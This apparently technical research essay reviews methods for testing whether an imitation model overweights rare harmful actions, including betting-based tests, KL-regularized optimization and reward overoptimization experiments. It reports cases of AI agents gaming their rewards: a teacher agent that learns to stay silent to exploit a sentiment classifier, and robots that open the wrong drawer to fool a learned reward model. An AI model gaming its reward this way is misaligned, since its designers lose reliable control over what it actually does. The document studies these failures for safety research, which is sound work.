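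The tester can avoid this by betting. Suppose the tester suspects that people split fewer than one invoice in 10,000. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets 90% of the current wealth that the next invoice won't be split, at odds that would be fair if the rate were one in 10,000. Each ordinary payment raises the wealth by 0.009%, and each split invoice loses 90% of it. If people split at least one invoice in 10,000, the wealth has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every decision and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

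With no split invoices, this takes about 33,300 decisions, 11% more than the fixed sample. If there is one split invoice, the bettor needs about 25,600 more decisions. The tester can also combine evidence from separate companies' records by multiplying the final wealth from each.

*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) presents a working test that decides whether a stream of texts comes from a language model. In each round, the test scores one text from the unknown source and one from a pool of human texts, then bets on the difference, using earlier results to set the stake. It declares the source a language model when its wealth reaches 1/α times the starting amount, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. Chen and Wang prove that the false alarm rate is at most α and that the test eventually detects any source whose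 average score differs from that of human texts.

They also point out that two different distributions can have the same average score, so a bettor's failure to win doesn't show that M is faithful. The guarantee is also weak for rare actions. The bound on the expected waiting time includes a term that grows with the fourth power of 1/(difference in average scores). If the score differs only on split invoices, the difference is 0.001 and this term is about a trillion rounds. The bet on one prescribed set does far better because the bettor already knows from the search where to look.

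*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a betting method for detecting when a data stream changes. The bettor learns where to look as the test runs, by repeatedly fitting a classifier to the data so far and using it to place later bets. The test is valid only if each bet is placed before the outcome it concerns. The method automates the separation between choosing a set and counting its cases.

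A learned bettor may win by using an irrelevant difference. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star and the learning agent can't. A classifier trained to tell the two apart learns that whoever collects a star is human. An agent trained to fool the classifier then pursues stars and may score very few points. Christiano proposes that the human expert inspect the classifier and avoid such giveaways. In the invoice test, the bettor might win because M writes longer payment notes than clerks do, so the tester should remove that difference and run the betting game again.

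### A model in place of people

The tester could ask another language model to play the clerk and sample it millions of times. This assumes that the model reproduces both the typical human choice and the spread of human choices. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality surveys. The leading general-purpose models showed only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation, averaged over nine tasks. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 0.93, although it was worse at predicting individuals.

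Even a moderate loss of spread has a large effect on rare actions. Suppose human answers follow a bell curve and the stand-in has the right average. About one in 740 human answers would be at least three standard deviations above that average. The last column shows how much a perfectly accurate M would seem to overweight such answers.

| Stand-in's spread relative to people's | Its probability for the answer | M's apparent ratio |
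|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 in 1,600 | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 1 in 110,000 | 150 |
| 0.53 | 1 in 130 million | 180,000 |

The opposite mistake occurs if the stand-in learned from the same text as M and shares its errors, because the ratio of their probabilities would be close to 1.

Other comparisons found similar problems with the spread of models' answers. In a simulated shopping task, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models recovered which brands people preferred under different promotions, but most models' answers about whether to buy at all did not vary or varied in the wrong direction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) studied business decisions such as order quantities and bids, the setting closest to an accounts office. The models often reproduced the direction of an experimental effect, but their answers were too concentrated.

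Training on human data helps models predict human behaviour. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called Chiron partly on virtual respondents whose answers match the averages and standard deviations in published experiments. On held-out studies, Chiron's average error in the size of experimental effects was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general models. But averages and standard deviations don't determine how often people take rare actions. With both fixed, the probability of an answer at least three standard deviations above the average can still be anywhere between zero and 10%. The usual benchmarks wouldn't reveal an error in that probability either, since BehaviorBench evaluates each task on roughly 100 to 1,000 cases, which is too few to measure rare actions accurately.

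A model is more useful to the test as a source with known probabilities, as in LeBrun and colleagues' experiments. The developer has the source play the clerk, trains a new imitator on its actions, and runs the search on that imitator. The source's exact probabilities then replace the estimate of H for single texts, and the developer can estimate the total for a set by sampling the source as often as necessary. This tests the training method rather than M itself, so it assumes that the method makes similar errors when it learns from people. The new imitator must learn from the same kind of background text as M, or M's errors may never arise. It also shouldn't start from the source's weights, because it would then begin with the right probabilities and the test would be too easy.

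## Two experiments in which an optimizer started from an imitator

Two research teams have built an optimizer on top of a learned imitator and examined how human the resulting behavior was. Cohen and colleagues trained a language-model agent that drifted away from anything a person would plausibly do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues added search to models of human players, which made the play stronger and often closer to people's, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). Neither team measured an overweighting ratio, but their results help explain when an optimizer amplifies an imitator's errors and when it corrects them.

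### What an ideal imitator leaves open

Cohen and colleagues start from an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing people's actions. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. The imitator gives more weight to programs that predict the data well, and predicts the next action with a weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, needs unlimited computing power, so it serves as a theoretical model of a very careful and open-minded learner.

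Suppose the clerks in the data have never handled an invoice in a foreign currency. For every program that predicts the clerks well, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the first foreign invoice arrives, and from then on predicts whatever action scores highest on U. Data from before that invoice can't distinguish the two programs, so the longer one gets less weight only because of its length. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the switching programs together hold at least a share 2^−Δ of the total weight. When the foreign invoice arrives, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ, and an optimizer can adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × log 2 nats.

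Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. For any U, any event E that happens now for the first time, and any score v below the best attainable, there is a policy P with an expected score above v and

KL(P‖M) < (K(U) + K(E) + K(v × M(history)) + d) × log 2.

The third term covers the threshold at which the policy's search accepts a plan, and d is a constant for the search code. The paper divides by log 2 where its proof allows multiplying, so the published bound is looser but still true. The formula doesn't include what people would do after the event. It also doesn't include the length of the agent's remaining life, because only the one-time switch adds to the bound.

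More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest event that has never happened more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not fix the problem either, because under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize U, even if the imitator is perfect.

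A budget of 10 nats covers about 14 bits and 20 nats about 29, which is surely too few to describe an event and a search procedure. If the description takes 300 bits, the policy needs up to 208 nats, and the theorem doesn't establish a risk from agents with smaller total budgets. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token accumulates 208 nats in about 21,000 tokens, and it can save them up by acting like M until something new happens. A single choice by a 0.01-quantilizer is much safer, since it makes the behaviour at most 100 times as likely. But a quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step could, in the worst case, make up the 300 bits in 46 steps.

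Real imitators may rule out too many actions, unlike the ideal imitator, which rules out too few. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes imitators for continuous control that can become overconfident far from the demonstrations. The KL penalty then becomes very large and pulls the agent towards the imitator's poor guesses.

In the forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point, arguing that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. If so, there will be situations where U still ranks actions confidently but M's predictions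 of what people would do are very uncertain, and these are the situations the theorem describes.

### A teacher who stops replying

For the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent plays a teacher in a chat, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The chat ends after 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the imitator M that the agent has to stay close to.

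A constant KL penalty per token didn't work. Once an agent had found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a KL budget for the whole chat into the agent's network, which sets how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its reward after training was much lower than the others'.

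The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Silent exchanges are also very short, so more of them fit into the chat. For instance, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, six would fit and earn 5.4 in total, while 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens would fit and earn 16. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A 10-nat budget was too small for the agents to adopt the new spacing or make every reply empty, but they used almost all of it to move in that direction.

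As in the theorem, most of the divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so further silence adds little divergence. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens instead of 256, with the same total budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the budget per token was half as large. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens was also silent more often than one with 10 nats for 256, although both had an average budget of about 0.04 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should keep track of the total divergence. This advice applies widely, since the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes KL distance from a reference model as the most popular restraint in such training as of 2026.

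GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, choosing which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often it chose the transcript of the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero.

| | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% (± 3.6) | 4.0% (± 2.2) |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% (± 4.1) | 29.0% (± 5.1) |
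| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (± 4.3) | 14.3% (± 4.0) |

So optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test one step of the theoretical argument, which is that near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it happens to score well with this classifier.

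### One conversation in 22,000

None of these comparisons involves a human teacher. To relate the result to people, Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent's divergence from H is above 10 nats, although its divergence from M is at most 10.

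Let A be the set of chats in which the teacher is repeatedly silent, and suppose that an agent allowed 10 nats of divergence from M always ends up in A. Its divergence is at least log(1/M(A)), so M(A) must be at least one in 22,000. This bound follows from the experiment. M overweights A if people produce such chats less often than that, but this is a guess because nobody counted how often they do.

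The measured half also depends on "always". If the agent lands in A with probability s, the 10 nats show only that M(A) is at least the value m that solves

s × log(s/m) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − m)) = 10.

| Share of the agent's chats in A | M(A) is at least | 
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

The guess follows only if the human rate is below the figure in the second column. Since the agents with 10 nats succeeded only in part, much depends on how the tester describes A. "At least one empty reply" would cover nearly all of the agent's chats, but also more human ones. The agents with 20 nats were silent more consistently, but for them even the figure in the first row becomes one in 485 million, and few people would trust their intuition about a rate that low.

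It is also unclear which people M imitates. Mixtral learned from text that may include worksheets with blank lines for pupils to fill in, or transcripts that lost their words during file conversion. M could then match that data and still make silence far more likely than it is among real teachers. For safety, the relevant comparison is with real teachers. Most of the disagreement would be about the first few turns, because a human-made text that already contains five blank replies would probably continue with a sixth.

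The experiment already includes the search half of an optimizer-targeted test. To complete the test, a tester would use the agent's transcripts to write a description, such as "the teacher gives at least five empty replies", and then estimate M(A) from fresh chats. The trained agent is a convenient proposal distribution for importance sampling because its probabilities and Mixtral's are both known. Volunteers would then play the teacher from the same opening, with Mixtral as the student. If M(A) is one in 22,000, it would take 66,000 human chats with no silent teacher to show that M overweights silence at all, and 660,000 to show a tenfold ratio. At five minutes each, 66,000 chats take 5,500 hours. An easier version would use an imitator with a public training set, such as Pythia, and count silent teachers in the data. This would reveal errors in what the imitator learned from the data, but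 not differences between the data and real teachers.

A reader in the forum discussion suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a chat as well as to its tokens, because a summary like "the teacher never speaks" would look abnormal. This can't help if the summaries are compared only with summaries of M's chats. Summarizing merges outcomes, which never increases a KL divergence, so a budget on the full text already limits the divergence of any summary. Summaries of human chats would add information, and people could supply them for the sets that a search has found.

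### Search that brought imitators closer to people

Jacob and colleagues started with Maia, a family of chess models trained on online games, each of which predicts the moves of players at a given rating. The models of weak players can play better than those players do, but the models improve much less than the players from one rating level to the next. The model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than they are in all but the fastest games. Jacob and colleagues suspected that it lacked planning, so they added a tree search.

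The search plays out possible continuations from the current position. At each step it tries the move with the highest sum of the value the move has shown so far and a bonus proportional to the imitator's probability for it. The bonus shrinks as the move gets more tries. A constant c sets the size of the bonus, so a large c keeps the search close to the imitator. The search approximately maximizes expected value minus λ × KL(M‖P). With the 50 playouts used here, λ is about c/7, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1.

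The table shows how often the most likely move matched the one a person had played, and how often the search beat the imitator alone. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own imitator on professional games.

| | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against imitator | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
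| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

The gains in accuracy are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. Held-out log loss also fell, from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. For chess players rated around 1100, the best gain in accuracy was only 0.2 points. For those rated around 1900, it rose from about 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in the slowest games. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players with time to think plan further ahead, so search does more to improve predictions of their moves.

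In Diplomacy and Hanabi, search made the agents stronger without clearly changing their prediction accuracy. In Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players move at once, a lightly optimized agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator it started from. It scored 21% against six copies of the imitator, compared with 14% for an equally strong player. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, light search raised the average score from 8.8 to 15.2 out of 25, while accuracy stayed at about 64%.

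### Why search can repair an imitator

A short calculation shows when this should happen. Let P be proportional to M(a) × exp(s × U(a)), where s is the strength of optimization, 1/β in the earlier notation. Then

KL(H‖P) = KL(H‖M) − s × (people's average U) + log Z(s),

where Z(s) is the average of exp(s × U) under M. At s = 0, this divergence changes at a rate equal to M's average U minus people's. A little optimization therefore brings the agent closer to people if people score higher on U than the imitator does. The divergence is smallest when the agent's average U equals people's, and beyond that point it rises again.

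In an invented chess position, the obvious recapture loses a piece three moves later. The imitator has learned that players usually recapture, but strong players often see the problem.

| Move | U | Imitator | People | Mild search (s = 2) | Strong search (s = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | −0.6 | 50% | 20% | 22% | almost 0 |
| Quiet defence | 0.1 | 20% | 45% | 35% | 83% |
| Anything else | 0 | 30% | 35% | 43% | 17% |
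| Average U | | −0.28 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| KL(H‖column), in nats | | 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

Mild search removes most of the error without more human data. When the search is strong, it finds better moves than people do, but its moves are less like human play than the imitator's were.

The chess results fit this pattern. The setting that predicted players' moves most accurately, c = 2, won 88% of its games against the imitator, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points. The imitator was weaker than the players by roughly that much, so the most accurate setting played at about their strength, although Jacob and colleagues didn't test it against people. An agent meant to outperform people has to be optimized past the point where it predicts them best.

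*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) repeated the idea with a newer version of Maia. The chess engine Stockfish scores the model's 16 most likely moves, and a small network, trained on human games, adjusts their probabilities. Carlson trained matching networks with and without the engine's scores to isolate their effect. The scores reduced the log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The reduction was largest, 41%, where the imitator's most likely move failed tactically and the player avoided it. In Go, search improved predictions of professionals by about 2% and made almost no difference for amateurs. Carlson's network learns from human games how much weight to give the engine's scores, so it improves M itself, and a developer could do the same before building a quantilizer.

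Carlson also found that between 76% and 98% of the original data for ratings above 3000 came from declared chess programs or from accounts that had broken the site's rules. A tester who counted such records as human decisions would overestimate how often people take the highest-scoring actions, and could fail to notice that an imitator gives those actions too much probability.

### Quality of U, novelty and strength

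Chess players try to win, which is also what the designers want, so optimizing U makes the imitator more like skilled players. Teachers don't try to maximize the total positivity of their students' replies, and an agent can raise that total by making the replies short and numerous. Slight optimization might still have made the teacher more like real teachers, if they get more positive replies than Mixtral does, but the agents in the experiment optimized far more than that.

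Even in the games, the optimizer worked with learned estimates of U, which become less reliable away from human play. The Hanabi results show the effect when both players search:

| | Imitator alone | λ = 10 | λ = 2 | λ = 0.5 | Search without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted | 64% | about 64% | 62% | 56% | 25% |
| Average score | 8.8 | 15.2 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 20.2 |

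The agent scored lower without regularization than with a little. Jacob and colleagues suggest, for a related case, that the model that guesses hidden cards gets worse as play becomes less familiar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the direction of such errors matters: policies did much better with KL regularization when the learned reward was an ordinary one, but better without it when the reward model was trained to err on the low side.

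Driving falls between the games and the chat, because a simple reward captures only part of what good drivers do. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated drivers for reaching a destination and penalized them for colliding or leaving the road. They regularized some of these drivers towards an imitator trained on as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

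| | Reward only | Reward and imitator (30 minutes of data) | Separate imitator (52 days of data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions among replayed human drivers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The regularized agents had fewer collisions than the separate imitator, but that imitator drove most like people. Regularization also reduced the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour from 23% to 2%, although the reward treated all collisions alike. A base distribution should give this kind of protection against harms that the designers left out of U.

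Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty and the tree search both use KL(M‖P), whereas Cohen and colleagues limited KL(P‖M), as does *SPACeR* (2025), another driving system. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction made little difference in their games, but it can matter a great deal for safety. An agent that copies M half the time and otherwise takes an action to which M gives zero probability has a KL(M‖P) of only 0.69 nats, while its KL(P‖M) is infinite. A penalty on KL(M‖P) therefore mainly stops the agent from abandoning what people do, and does little to stop it from adding actions people never take.

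The games also gave the optimizer fewer chances to reach unfamiliar situations. Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy in positions that people had reached, whereas the teacher's silences created transcripts unlike those it started from. The regularized driving agents did worse in less familiar situations, with their at-fault collision rate rising from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenarios.

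The searches were also limited. With 50 playouts, a tree search can examine only a few moves, mostly ones with high probability under the imitator, and the Diplomacy agent chose from at most 30 likely actions. Neither would often find an action to which M assigns a probability of one in 22,000, whereas the teacher had six million training steps to find one. Strong optimization made agents play less like humans even when U was exactly right. Top Go programs trained without human games matched only 35% to 43% of human moves, while the imitator matched 58%.

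The accuracy and log loss in chess and Go are averages over human data, so they give little information about overweighted actions. Suppose an optimizer lowers M's log loss on ordinary invoices by 0.1 nats but also raises the probability of splitting an invoice to 5%. The splitting adds about 0.05 nats to the log loss, so the agent still scores better than M on held-out data, even though it splits invoices 50,000 times as often as clerks do.

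## What reward overoptimization experiments add

Researchers have studied optimizers that follow a flawed score far more thoroughly than optimizers that start from a flawed imitator. In a typical experiment, true quality rises as the optimizer optimizes a learned score more strongly, then levels off or falls. These experiments show how selection picks out errors, but the errors are in the score, so applying the results to an imitator requires care.

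### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later studies build on. Developers of chat models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize the chat model against its scores. Measuring how much this optimization harms true quality would take many human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. The gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 90% of its choices. An optimizer then searched for answers that the proxy scored highly, and the gold model scored those answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much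 larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the optimized model from the one it started as. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

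The gold gain is the average gold score minus the starting model's average, on a scale where gold scores have a variance of 1. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Both constants depend on the optimizer and on the proxy's size and training data.

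The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3.5 million | 14.1 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak gain is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20 nats.

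Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They calculated the KL divergences for best-of-n from the usual formula, so the true divergences may be somewhat smaller.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early.

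These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can look very different. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

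Gao and colleagues think the average gold score falls mainly because the optimizer reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy that learned from short answers that longer is better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise wouldn't explain the fall if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, because selecting for a higher proxy score would then always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose.

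### Optimization without a reward model

A developer can also train the chat model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of regularization. GPT-4 judged the summaries in place of a gold model.

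Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well. Models with loose regularization often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. These methods imply a reward for each answer, based on how much training has raised its probability. Among models of the same size, how accurately this implied reward picked out preferred answers had no visible relation to summary quality.

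Rafailov and colleagues suggest that too many different models can minimize the training objective. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and one favouring the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest for any model that gives these two answers equal probability. This includes a model that gives each of them 50%, but also one that puts all its probability on the third answer, which appears in no comparison. In a small artificial task with a single preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

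An imitator trained on log-likelihood can't give zero probability to answers that people choose, because its loss would be infinite. Preference training isn't designed to reduce KL(H‖M), so a low held-out loss before it may be no guide to M afterwards. If the developer's base distribution is a preference-trained chat model, the tester should measure overweighting on the finished model.

### How much optimization the data can support

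Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a share p of all answers suits any given prompt, and the developer has m comparisons. For any optimizer,

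gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL budget, log(1 + 2pm))).

The KL budget limits how hard the optimizer can select. With k nats, it can do about as well as taking the best of e^k random answers, which is roughly √(2k) standard deviations above average. The data also limit selection, because the comparisons cover at most 2m answers, of which about 2pm suit the prompt, and provide no information about the quality of other answers. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so gains can grow as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the amount of data.

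If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the data limit is 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000. This 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain from 2.3σ to 4.2σ, which is less than double. A developer who raises the KL budget beyond the data limit gets no further guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log(m) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log(m) explained 99.0%, and one based on m explained only 57%. With noisy labels, log(m) fit slightly better than √log(m). With noise-free labels, the advantage of √log(m) was clearer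 for the larger proxies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

### What held-out accuracy predicts

A reward model's held-out accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it prefers the right answer. Like an imitator's held-out log-likelihood, it is an average over data that no optimizer selected. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that proxy reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size, and found weak evidence for this with best-of-1,000 sampling.

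Later studies found that a reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to find the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each model chose the best of 16 answers.

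Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good chat models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they and the chat model being trained had started from different models. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

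Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the optimized model was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different results. The most predictive test comparisons were between top-ranked and middling answers for reinforcement learning, and between middling and poor answers for best-of-n. Drawing the test answers from the model to be optimized did not reliably help. A tester should therefore choose actions by their rank as well as by their source.

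### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A model can be accurate on average but wrong about exactly the outcomes that optimization favours. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this with simulated robots in *CriticHack*. They told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with Robometer, a reward model that estimates success from camera images. For comparison, they trained other robots on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete.

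| | Starting robot | Change after training on Robometer | Change after training on the true record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 17.2% | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Failed and opened the upper drawer | 14.1% | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

The two usual checks would have missed the problem, because the robot's success rate went up and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were easy cases in which the robot achieved very little. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% to 24% of trials, compared with 10% after training on the true record.

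Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the formula for a KL-regularized optimizer. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.61 on average and all attempts at 0.32, so these failures increased even though successes scored slightly higher. When optimization is strong, the highest scores matter most, so wrong-drawer failures displace successes too if they receive the highest scores.

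A developer can run this check before training by labelling and scoring a few hundred of the starting robot's attempts. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Wrong-block stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

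The check is well suited to common failures. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% of the starting robot's attempts, so a few hundred attempts contained many of them. A tester still has to search for rare actions before using the rule to judge which ones a KL-regularized optimizer would favour.

### More accurate judges, worse stories

In another experiment, training with a less accurate judge model often produced a better story-writing model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some of these judges reasoned before answering, and others answered immediately. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories.

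At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did on stories written by people. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the writer with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings, and the advantage was statistically clear in five. Raychev and colleagues also saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than the later version with 82.3%.

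It is unclear whether reasoning caused this, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was an immediate judge from the same model family, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the other immediate judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer and preferred the story from the writer trained by an immediate judge in 42 of them, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best writer trained by an immediate judge opened with the same line, so a gold model can evidently give high ratings to stories that a human reader would soon tire of.

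### A wrong score and a wrong base distribution

In a quantilizer built on a learned imitator, the utility function U can score a harmful action too high, and the imitator M can give that action a higher probability than its frequency among people. Overoptimization experiments vary the first error and take the starting model as given. So does the chat experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which a teacher learned to stay silent.

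The two errors multiply. For a KL-regularized optimizer of strength s, Luo and colleagues' formula gives the probability of any set of actions A:

P(A) = H(A) × (M(A)/H(A)) × (average of exp(s × U) over M's actions in A) / (average of exp(s × U) over all of M's actions).

The middle factor is the overweighting ratio, and the last factor, the ratio of the two averages, describes selection by U. M's error therefore does the most damage when U ranks the harmful action high.

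In the invoice example, suppose splitting has the highest U but a true value of −10, while every other payment has a true value of 0. With n = 100, best-of-n splits 0.01% of invoices if it starts from H and 9.5% if it starts from M. The average loss is 0.001 from H and 0.95 from M, although U and n are the same and the usual formula gives 3.6 nats for both. A gold curve that starts from M would show only the loss of 0.95. A researcher would probably blame U, and training U better could fix the problem, but so could making M more accurate.

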